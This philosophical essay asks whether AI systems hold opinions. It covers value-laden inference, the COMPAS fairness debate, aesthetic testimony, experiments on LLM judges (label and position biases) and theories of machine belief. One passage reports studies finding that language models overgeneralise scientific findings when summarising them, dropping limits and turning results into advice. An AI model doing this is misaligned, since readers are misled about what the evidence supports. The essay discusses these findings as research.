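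Norton goes too far if he means that this settles every choice, because informed chemists once disagreed about whether the oxygen theory or the earlier phlogiston theory explained more of what mattered. But like the astronomer's view about Europa, the chemists' views were opinions about a matter of fact, and the answer did not depend on anyone's preferences. A machine's preference for the simpler of two theories is also an opinion about a matter of fact, unless the machine prefers simple theories for their beauty and would still prefer them if they predicted badly.

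### Assumptions that the data do not supply

Every method of learning from data needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Suppose the engineer sorts bridge supports by whether they have rust and whether they have cracks, which gives four types. Each type either holds or fails under a test load, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of results. She finds that supports with no damage or only rust hold and those with only cracks fail, but she has not tested any with both. Two of the 16 patterns fit her results. In one, supports with both fail, and in the other they hold.

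She will predict that they fail, because extra damage rarely makes a support stronger. A program with the opposite bias might predict that they hold. If both patterns are equally likely, each prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right. In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved more generally that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, when results are averaged over every possible pattern with equal weight for each. Such results are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

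In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2021), Ravit Dotan uses the theorem to argue that choosing between hypotheses always involves non-epistemic values. If no method is more accurate than any other in advance, accuracy cannot be the reason for choosing one. But the engineer has no reason to give all patterns equal weight, because she knows things about steel. "Extra damage rarely makes a support stronger" is a factual claim that could turn out to be false. Norton holds that background facts like this are what justify learning from evidence in general. Asking how she knows those facts, and then how she knows whatever supports them, eventually leads to Hume's problem of justifying any inference from past to future. That problem is unsolved, but the assumptions she relies on are still factual even if she cannot prove them.

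Prior probabilities raise the same issue. A prior is how likely a hypothesis is before the new evidence comes in. Say a scan detects 90 per cent of hidden cracks and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound supports. If 1 per cent of such supports have hidden cracks, then by Bayes's theorem the chance that a support with a positive scan is cracked is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

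If 20 per cent have them, the same scan gives about 0.82. Two engineers might differ this much about the scan because they have different records of old bridges. Rudolf Carnap tried to make the support that evidence gives a hypothesis a matter of logic, but Jeffrey noticed that even he described the choice between his formulas as a practical decision. That decision need not be a moral one, since a person can choose a formula because she expects it to predict well. Someone who raises the prior because a collapse would be terrible has made the mistake that Douglas warns against, and should have changed the cost instead.

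### Values in machine learning

Designers of learning systems face Rudner's problem whenever they decide which errors a system should avoid. Justin Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2022) examines programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. He argues that these programs are value-laden in much the way human decisions are, because designing them requires trade-offs. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* criticises the idea that values affect only the data that go into a program and the decisions people make using its output. She argues that this idea leaves out choices within the design itself, and she reads the debate about fairness in these programs as a continuation of the older debate about inductive risk.

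That debate began in earnest in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from COMPAS, a program that Florida courts used. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

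Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in another. A program flags 75 people in the first group and 25 in the second. In each group, 60 per cent of those it flags reoffend, as do 20 per cent of the rest, so a flag means the same in both groups. But of the people who will not reoffend, it flags 30 out of 50 in the first group and only 10 out of 70 in the second. Researchers have proved that, when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise the meaning of its scores and also the rates at which it wrongly flags people and wrongly clears them. Choosing which to equalise is a moral decision that cannot be made by collecting more data.

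Similar choices arise when researchers study models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that how precisely an explanation should match a network's workings depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only needs to monitor a model may accept a rougher explanation than someone who wants to understand it fully. Here, as with COMPAS, the values belong first to the people who build or study the system, since a program can be value-laden, like the smoke alarm, without holding any of those values.

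When people ask a chatbot for a summary, they also ask it to decide what is worth mentioning. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. A summary might drop the limits of a sample or turn a finding about a treatment into a recommendation to use it. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more.

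Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its rates may no longer apply. But the results show that a summary can go beyond its evidence even when the user asks only for the facts, and that it can turn a finding into advice. If a chatbot condenses the engineer's report to "the steel is sound" and omits that she tested only three samples, readers of the summary can't ask whether three were enough. The results don't show that the models valued bold conclusions, because the models could have learned to overstate findings from press releases or from raters who liked confident answers.

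## Aesthetic judgement and the need for first-hand experience

An engineer can judge the safety of a bridge she has never visited if she trusts the measurements. An editor who has only heard about a poem seems to be in a worse position to judge it, even if everything she has heard is accurate. Most people would tell her to read the poem before deciding whether it is better than another. Philosophers have tried to explain why, and some of their explanations would also disqualify a machine from making aesthetic judgements.

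### Kant's pleasure and Hume's judges

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant wrote that a man who calls Canary wine agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him. If he calls a poem beautiful, he means more than that he enjoys it, and he expects everyone else to agree, but he cannot prove to them that it is beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) explains that such a proof would need a "principle of taste", which names a concept such that anything falling under it is beautiful. A person could then deduce the beauty of a poem without reading it. Kant thought that no such principles exist, and that a man unmoved by a poem that a hundred people admire can see that "the agreement of others gives no valid proof of the judgement about beauty".

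Kant held that a judgement of taste rests on a pleasure that does not depend on wanting to own or use the object. He traced this pleasure to imagination and understanding working freely together. He thought that because everyone has both faculties, a person may expect others to share the pleasure. On this account, a machine that feels no pleasure makes no judgement of taste, even if it writes that a poem is beautiful.

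Requiring pleasure for aesthetic judgement seems too strict even for people. An editor who has read two hundred submissions in one day may feel only tiredness and still recognise that the next poem is good. A follower of Kant could answer that she is estimating how she would feel if she were rested. But in that case, much of what critics write is also estimates of this kind, and a machine might be able to make them too.

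David Hume also started from feeling, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), but his standard is easier to investigate. It is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense and fine discrimination, are practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Others laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

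A laboratory instrument could also have detected the iron in the wine, and a language model might detect an echo of an older poem that most readers miss. But Hume's judges must like or dislike what they notice, because their feelings set the standard. A machine without feelings could not be one of them. It could still predict their joint verdict, and on Hume's account the editor could learn from a correct prediction which poem is better.

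### Sibley's thesis and trained networks

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of visible features guarantees that an aesthetic word such as "graceful", "delicate" or "garish" applies. Whether a vase is delicate depends on features that anyone with normal eyesight can see, such as pale colours and thin curves, but another vase with pale colours and thin curves may just be insipid. By contrast, someone who knows that a flat figure has four equal straight sides and four right angles can conclude that it is square without looking. Sibley did allow that features can rule an aesthetic description out, as when a painting can't be garish because it is entirely in pale greys.

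A neural network learns from examples and nobody gives it a list of conditions, but its weights still fix a condition for calling an image of a vase "delicate", although that condition may have billions of terms. This doesn't refute Sibley, because the condition only determines what the network outputs, and the output may be wrong. Somebody has to look at the vase to find out. If the human brain follows physical laws, a similar condition presumably exists for what an art critic says, and nobody concludes from this that she lacks taste.

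Sibley imagined a man who knows that he lacks taste and hides it by studying what critics say. He works out generalisations from their remarks and often says the right thing. Sibley thought that the man could never be confident, because a slight change in a work might make his conclusions wrong. Researchers could test a model for this weakness by changing single words in poems, choosing changes that good readers agree ruin them, and checking whether the model's verdicts change too. If a model passed many such tests, researchers could not tell it from a sensitive reader by its verdicts, though Sibley would still ask whether it had perceived anything.

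Language models can largely agree about the features of two answers and still disagree about which answer is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs, all written in response to users' queries, and compare them on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. They set aside two models that strongly favoured one position in the attribute comparisons. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. In one case the models split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific. When two models agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners in 14.5 per cent of cases.

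Agreement about features thus did not settle the verdict, as Sibley would expect. However, a weighted sum of the attributes predicted the models' choices about 82 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement seems to come from weighting the attributes differently, as when the editor chooses between metre and imagery. This is also compatible with Sibley's view, because a formula can predict a judge's choices without being what makes those choices right.

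### The acquaintance principle

In 1980, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the demand for first-hand experience its usual name, the acquaintance principle. He wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that people can pass them to one another only within very narrow limits. According to the entry *Acquaintance Principle* in the International Lexicon of Aesthetics, a good number of philosophers treat such experience as the only legitimate source of aesthetic beliefs.

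The principle is about legitimate aesthetic judgements, so it could be true without showing that a machine lacks aesthetic opinions. A man who decides from reviews that a film is dreadful has an opinion about it, even if he has no right to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers use "aesthetic judgement" to mean a state of appreciation instead of a belief. Hearsay can't produce appreciation, but the man still believes that the film is dreadful.

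Taken literally, Wollheim's principle would rule out judging a painting from a good photograph. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) therefore lets "aesthetic surrogates" stand in for a work if they present enough of its aesthetic features. It also separates two versions of the principle. Object-acquaintance requires experience of the work itself or a surrogate for it. Property-acquaintance requires experience of the aesthetic property being judged. To judge that a piece of music is solemn, for example, a person must have experienced solemnity, or something close enough to it, though perhaps in other music.

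Critics of the principle often cite conceptual art. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp submitted a signed urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*, and Louise Hanson has argued that people can judge works like this from a description. Sauchelli replies that someone may well learn from a description that *Fountain* changed the history of art, but that this is not an aesthetic judgement. He adds that if a work consists partly of an idea in words, a good description can be a surrogate for it, much as an English translation is for *Death in Venice*. This defends the principle partly by widening what counts as experience. If reading a suitable description is enough for some works, a model that reads the description arguably meets the requirement for those works too.

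"Optimists" about aesthetic testimony think that a person can legitimately believe a painting is beautiful because a reliable critic has told her so, and "pessimists" deny it. Jon Robson, on the optimists' side, has argued that merely learning that a piece is a requiem, and not a lullaby, gives us some idea of how it is beautiful. Sauchelli answers that it does so only for people who have already heard solemn music. He compares anyone else to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Someone who has never heard solemn music could be told that the requiem is solemn and repeat the sentence without fully understanding it.

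The comparison is persuasive, but it supports a weaker requirement than Wollheim wanted. Sauchelli concludes only that property-acquaintance survives Robson's arguments. A woman who has heard a dozen requiems meets that requirement, so it allows her to take a friend's word that a thirteenth is solemn.

### What a model receives

A text-only model that has read a thousand descriptions of a painting is in roughly Mary's position. Descriptions are no substitute for a painting, and the model has never seen any painting at all. Optimists about testimony might still allow it to repeat the critics' verdict, as they would allow a person who had only read the reviews.

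A model that processes images receives numbers for the colours in a photograph of the painting, and Sauchelli counts a photograph as a surrogate. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) reports that researchers could read a range of aesthetic attributes from such models' activations using linear probes, simple formulas each fitted to detect one feature. So these models can extract aesthetic information from the picture itself, without a critic's description.

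Whether the model experiences the painting depends on what "experience" means. Sauchelli requires that it not come from inference or other people's testimony, and the model might meet that condition. His comparison with Mary sets a stronger condition, since Mary lacks knowledge of what it is like to see red. Researchers have no agreed way to find out whether there is anything it is like to be a model looking at a picture, so this stronger form of the acquaintance principle can't yet serve as a test for machine opinion.

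A text model receives every word of a poem in order, as a reader does. It may miss the sound, because it gets tokens instead of syllables, while a hearing reader can hear in her head that "sea" rhymes with "me". A model can learn from other texts which words rhyme, as a reader who was born deaf can, but it may learn this badly. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 poems that three models had written in the style of the Tang dynasty. The scholars found serious faults of prosody, the rules for the sound of the verse, which the models that judged the poems failed to penalise. On theme and language, the scholars' scores and the models' had a correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. These models judged Tang verse poorly, but that doesn't show they lacked first-hand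 experience of the poems, since a careless student can read a poem and overlook the same faults.

### Saying that something is delicious

Everyday language has its own version of the acquaintance principle. "The soup contains saffron, but I haven't tasted it" sounds normal, while "the soup is delicious, but I haven't tasted it" sounds wrong. A speaker who says the soup is *not* delicious also implies that she has tried it. The implication disappears if she says it "must be" delicious, or "apparently" is.

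Linguists and philosophers disagree about why calling soup delicious implies that the speaker has tasted it. Dilip Ninan (2014) suggested that people should assert only what they know, and that nobody knows whether soup is delicious without tasting it. Nils Franzén (2018) argued that calling soup delicious expresses the speaker's reaction, which she can't have before tasting it. A chatbot that calls a curry delicious is claiming knowledge it lacks if Ninan is right, or expressing a reaction it never had if Franzén is right.

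However, few users will conclude that the chatbot has eaten the curry. They will probably take the chatbot to mean that people like the dish, and speakers do use "delicious" on behalf of others. A man who watches his cat empty the bowl can call the new cat food delicious without having tried it. The chatbot's claim may be true in this sense, and "people who make this curry tend to love it" would express it without implying that the chatbot has tasted the dish.

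The sentences about poems differ in the same way. "I found the second poem moving" implies that the speaker felt something, while "The second poem is better" normally implies only that the speaker has read both. A chatbot given both texts has at least processed every word. The film, the soup and the poem therefore need different disclaimers, and a general statement that a machine cannot have tastes fits none of them very well.

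### Whose taste makes the verdict true

"Delicious" is also the standard example in work by Max Kölbel (2004) and others on faultless disagreement. In such a disagreement neither side is mistaken, as in the dispute over coriander. Hume left some room for it among good critics, writing that a man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Kant would allow such disagreement about the taste of Canary wine but not about beauty.

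It is hard to explain how two friends can disagree about whether coriander is delicious. If "coriander is delicious" just means "I like coriander", they don't contradict each other, any more than a tall man and a short man do when one says "I'm tall" and the other says "I'm not". But if coriander simply is or isn't delicious, one of the friends is wrong.

Relativists answer that the friends dispute a single claim whose truth depends on a judge. In Peter Lasersohn's version (2005), a sentence is true or false relative to a possible world *w* and a judge *j*. Applied to the two poems, this gives:

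"B is better" is true at (*w*, *j*) if and only if B is better than A by the standards that *j* has in *w*.

An aesthetic claim about a poem may be true relative to a reader who cares most about imagery and false relative to one who cares most about metre. The relevant standards are usually the speaker's, but can be someone else's, such as the cat's when its owner calls a cat food tasty. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane argues that whoever is assessing the claim supplies the standards. On his view, if an editor's taste changes, she should call her old verdict false and withdraw it, even though she was entitled to give it at the time.

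Critics object that two friends who disagree have little left to argue about if each grants that the other's view is true relative to the person who holds it. MacFarlane replies that, from any single point of view, they can't both be right. That may be enough for a disagreement, but it doesn't explain why one friend should care about converting the other.

When a chatbot outputs "B is better", it may be predicting the user's taste, which machines can do quite well. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste in images and predicts their ratings. People's own ratings shifted over time by more than the system's error. But an accurate prediction is not the system's own opinion, just as a man can choose the right perfume for his wife without liking it himself.

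The judge could also be the average rater, since post-training rewards answers that raters prefer. "B is better" would then be a factual claim about a group of people, and a poll could check it. Users might reasonably want to know which group, because untrained raters and magazine editors can have opposite tastes in poetry.

If the machine is the judge, it must have standards of its own. MacFarlane's theory does not remove this difficulty. On his account, a reader can assess the sentence by her own standards, whatever the machine's are, but a speaker may assert only what is true by the speaker's standards at the time. Whether the chatbot was entitled to its verdict therefore still depends on whether it has any standards, and a preference for whichever poem comes first would hardly count as one.

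### Experiments on machine verdicts

Some models' judgements of poetry closely match literary reputation. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues gave 90 poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Thirty poems came from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, 30 from middling magazines, and 30 from an amateur website where they had received no praise. Each model ranked the poems for quality in 100 random sets of 15. The averaged rankings correlated with the prestige of the source at 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. When non-experts rated the same poems for quality in an earlier study by Carolyn Lamb and colleagues, the correlation was −0.33, which means they tended to prefer the amateurs' poems.

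Prestige is a rough measure of merit, and Sawicki and colleagues did not use a panel of experts. They also told the models to list each poem with its author's name, so the models may have recognised some of the poets.

Results can differ when texts are anonymous. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a blinded study of 30 pairs of texts, in which reviewers and a model could prefer either text or call a tie. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63.3 per cent of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40 per cent. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078 for quality. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the model agreed with the reviewers much more closely on whether texts followed instructions, which can be checked.

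Experts often disagree with one another too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites figures from Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024), whose experts applied the same pass-or-fail tests to short stories. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for theme, about 0.4 for originality and 0.27 for coherence. So a model that disagrees with one expert about a story's originality has not obviously made a mistake.

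Models agree with one another more about some arts than others. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of songs or pairs of music videos by the same K-pop girl group, across 14 groups. Six versions of audio models heard 373 songs, and 28 versions of vision models watched 278 videos without sound. The models saw no titles or sales figures and judged every pair five times in each order. The results work out to an average correlation between two models' rankings of 0.45 to 0.76 for the videos, depending on the group, and about −0.04 to 0.31 for the songs. Many of the vision models were different sizes of the same product, so their agreement may reflect shared training more than the quality of the videos.

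Wang and colleagues used both orders because models often favour an option for its position. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) cites a comparison of 15 model judges by Shi and colleagues (2025), in which the strength of this bias varied with the judge, the task and the difference in quality between the options. The bias can be fairly mild. In the study with 30 pairs, the model kept its preference about writing quality in 83.3 per cent of cases when the order was swapped. The model was much more consistent with itself than with the human reviewers.

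Labels can have a large effect on judgements of style. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 retell the story in 30 of these styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted each style better, with no labels, with correct "human" and "AI" labels, or with those labels swapped.

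| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | Models' choices of GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models favoured the text labelled as human. The results were much the same with other label wordings and with random sampling turned off.

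A reader may have good reason to care who wrote a text, since a clumsy sentence can be a joke if the author is known for parody. But authorship doesn't affect whether a text avoids the letter *e*, as one of Queneau's styles requires. GPT-4's attempt at that style contained nine *e*s. The models chose it 28.9 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled and 63.9 per cent when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, the share fell from 38.7 per cent with the correct label to 18.2 per cent with the human label, though only about 30 people saw each version.

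The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. The chosen text changed in 32.5 per cent of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts obeyed a formal rule, the argument switched sides 30.1 per cent of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9 per cent of the time.

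If the editor's chatbot behaves like this, she should remove the poets' names before asking it which poem is better. Its answer may still express a preference when the names are there, but that preference is weak evidence of the poems' quality, just as a wine snob's preference for a famous label is weak evidence of the wine's.

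## What it takes to hold a judgement as one's own

Someone who trusts a wine's label more than their own taste still has an opinion of the wine, but a pocket calculator that prints "this poem is good" has no opinion of the poem. Both verdicts are badly founded, so the difference must be that the person is committed to what they say. Testing a chatbot by its attitude means asking whether it has this kind of commitment. Some philosophers think such commitment requires caring or feeling, while others look only for a reliable pattern in what a speaker says and does.

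### Calculating without caring

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers calculate but do not judge. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the main passages. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's decision would be "nothing more than a determined calculation", with only one possible outcome. He conceded that computers might make legal or psychiatric decisions and get some of them right, but always on grounds that no human being should accept.

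Having only one possible outcome doesn't distinguish machines from people, because human brains may follow fixed laws too. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may call either of two poems better, but adding randomness to a calculation doesn't make it a judgement. Weizenbaum's conclusion was about which tasks people should hand over: "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Someone could agree with him and still think that computers have opinions, even if those opinions are foolish.

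The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". A reader has to understand shame to follow a story about a man who makes a fool of himself, and Haugeland thought that only someone who cares what kind of person she is can understand shame. He later argued that thinking about objects at all takes commitment. If a chess player sees a rook move diagonally, she looks again rather than just noting its new position, and if it really did move that way, she refuses to accept the move.

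Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who drew on Haugeland, developed the argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning". They manipulate representations that people can interpret, without understanding what the representations are about. Judgement, in a definition that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". His argument amounts to this:

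1. A system that judges is committed to the world. It can distinguish how things are from how it represents them, and it gives way to the world when the two differ.
2. A system can be committed in this way only if something is at stake for it, so that being right or wrong matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to present AI systems.
4. So present AI systems reckon but do not judge.

Lucy Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes Smith's example of a computer whose user tells it to copy a file to a memory stick. If a trickster swaps the stick at the last moment, the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick, because it can't distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot.

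That example is dated, because a coding agent, a language model that works through a task with tools such as a file system, can now check a stick's name and contents before copying anything. Agents also run the programs they write and revise them when tests fail, which looks much like deferring to the world. Smith could answer that the agent still doesn't care which stick it wrote to. Mitchell agrees with him about today's chatbots because, in her view, they have no self for which anything could be at stake.

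The argument then depends on what "matter" means. If it means felt concern, it is as hard to check for in a machine as the experience of looking at a painting. If it means that a system reliably acts to avoid certain outcomes, even when this hinders its other goals, researchers can test for it, but premise 3 is no longer obvious.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that Smith's conception of judgement is very demanding even for human beings, and Smith admits that people often fall short of it. Pamuk argues that the capacity for judgement alone is therefore a weak reason to keep people in charge of a decision. We would also need to know how often they use it, and whether their failures do more harm than a machine's. She adds that Smith gives no way of telling which tasks need judgement, and that people's views about this change. Mental arithmetic was once considered genius, but people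 came to dismiss it as mindless after machines took it over.

Her objection is even stronger when the question is who has opinions. Smith describes what it takes to judge well, but a test for opinions has to include people who judge badly. A woman who skims the two sea poems on a bus and decides that the second is better has an opinion, even though she has not deliberated dispassionately and has little at stake.

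### The argument from feeling

Another argument builds on Ayer's view that evaluative words express feelings. If he is right and language models have no feelings, a model that calls a poem good expresses no judgement of its own.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas develops this into a theory of what models do instead. He argues that a model's moral language expresses the "compressed, probabilistic average" of the attitudes in its training text. On this view, a chatbot that calls the estate tax unfair is rather like an opinion poll, which can show that most voters disapprove of the tax without itself disapproving of anything.

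"Average" can't be quite right, because post-training changes which attitudes a model expresses. But a model could depart from the average without feeling anything, so if judging requires feeling, this does not show that models hold opinions.

That requirement is the weak point, because it would disqualify the economist who feels nothing about the estate tax and the editor who is too tired to enjoy a good poem. Some later philosophers in Ayer's tradition require less than he did. Simon Blackburn, whom Dogkas also cites, ties evaluative language to choices and actions, and Allan Gibbard holds that calling something the thing to do expresses a plan. On Gibbard's account, a person who thinks the second poem is the one to print has in effect decided what to do if she were the editor. Anyone who wants to exclude machines on these grounds would have to show that they have no plans or settled tendencies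 to choose, which is less obvious than that they have no feelings.

To study judgements that seem to come from feeling, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues began in the 1990s to ask people about acts that break a taboo but harm nobody, such as a family eating their pet dog after a car has killed it. Many people insist that such acts are wrong even when they can't say why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports a test of this kind on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less inclined to prevent them. As with people, how wrong they rated an act depended on how much they said it bothered them, not on how harmful they thought it was.

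In a second study, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked directly. In a comparison case where the user's intent was openly malicious, it refused every time.

The models would probably show the human pattern whether or not they felt disgust. People who write about eating a pet tend to say it disgusts them, and seldom that it harms anyone. A network that learns to predict their sentences will therefore learn to link "wrong" with "disgusting" in such cases. With people, we have evidence of disgust besides what they write, such as their faces and appetite.

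GPT-5's readiness to help does not show that its condemnation was empty. A librarian may disapprove of a reader's project and still fetch the book because she thinks that is her job. We would learn more from checking whether the condemnation affected anything else the model did, such as how thoroughly it helped or whether it suggested an alternative.

### Belief, assent and interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished beliefs from opinions in *How to Change Your Mind* (1978). A dog can believe there is food in its bowl, since it behaves accordingly. An opinion, for Dennett, is a commitment to the truth of a sentence, rather like a bet, so only language users can have one. A person's opinions and beliefs may conflict. For example, an editor may sincerely assent to "rhyme is old-fashioned" and still prefer rhymed poems whenever she has to choose.

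A chatbot can easily produce the sentence "the second poem is better", but it's less clear that it bets on the sentence being true. A person who assents to the sentence accepts that she must defend it, or withdraw it if shown that she misread a line. A chatbot usually does one or the other when a user presses it, because it processes its earlier reply before producing the next one. But the bet may lapse when the conversation ends. In Dennett's terms, a chatbot might be the reverse of a dog, with opinions of a sort but no beliefs behind them.

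Dispositional accounts define belief by what someone would do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A single verdict on the poems is weak evidence of a disposition. A chatbot that held the verdict would also choose the second poem for an anthology, keep to its choice if the poems were presented in the opposite order, and perhaps make the first poem more like the second if asked to improve the first.

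*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that a dispositionalist must check whether all of a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. It discusses the "language agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by giving a language model a memory and goals. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents consulted their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. If that agent had to choose between two poems for the party, its preference would help to explain what it did next. A chatbot that answers only one question gives a dispositionalist much less evidence.

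Dennett and Donald Davidson defended interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Dennett wrote that if we can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent, it "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The system needs no particular internal mechanism. On this view, a chatbot prefers the second poem if assuming that it does predicts its behaviour better than a simpler assumption, such as that it always picks whichever poem comes last.

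Most philosophers think that belief takes more than this. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system has real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba robot vacuum has quasi-beliefs about the layout of a flat if it carries a map. Observers could therefore establish that a chatbot quasi-prefers the second poem and leave open whether it really prefers it.

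Congdon objects that if a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs immediately reverse. He thinks a state so easy to reverse is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. Chalmers answers worries about inconsistency by arguing that a consistent core is enough for interpretation. An actor's statements also reverse when he plays a villain, but nobody concludes that he has no views, so what matters is how much stays the same. If a chatbot praises the worse poem while playing the villain, but drops the part as soon as the user says "stop" and gives its usual verdict, something in it has stayed the same throughout.

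Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. Congdon explains that Chalmers rejects the model itself, because its weights are only numbers until hardware runs them. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because companies can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing. He settles on the "thread", the series of steps in one conversation, each of which inherits the record of those before it. On this view, one thread could prefer the second poem while another, running on the same model at the same time, preferred the first.

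### Views that nobody owns

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that a chatbot's sentences literally mean nothing. He draws on several theories of meaning. Depending on the theory, a speaker must have the right causal connections to things, intend to communicate, or follow conventions that she could have broken. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for a similar conclusion on the grounds that LLMs lack suitable intentions. Both views have to explain how people still learn things from chatbots.

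Mallory thinks users engage in make-believe. If we tell someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we invite them to imagine Italy as a boot, but they learn where a real town is. Mallory applies this to Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took her request as evidence of delusion, but Mallory thinks the secretary could join in a fiction without believing it.

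If Mallory is right, when a chatbot says it prefers the second of two poems, the preference belongs only to a fictional critic. The user may still learn something true, for instance that the second poem has a half-rhyme she had missed. But she can't learn what the chatbot thinks of the poem, because it has no opinion of it.

Calling all of this make-believe is odd. A child who pretends the floor is lava can stop and walk across it, but an engineer who uses a chatbot to check her figures doesn't seem to be pretending that it has found a mistake. Mallory also limits his theory to the chatbots of his time and accepts that a future system with intentions would fall outside it. We would therefore have to know whether a newer chatbot has intentions before applying the theory to it, and that is much of what we wanted to find out.

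Murray Shanahan is more cautious. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to the user's questions, and finally names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player would normally have chosen an object at the start, but the model had not settled on one.

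A verdict about poems could work in the same way. If a model gives both "first" and "second" a good chance of coming next, the word it happens to print may create the character's taste rather than report an existing one. A model that writes private notes before answering could choose an object or a poem in the notes, as long as it can still read them later.

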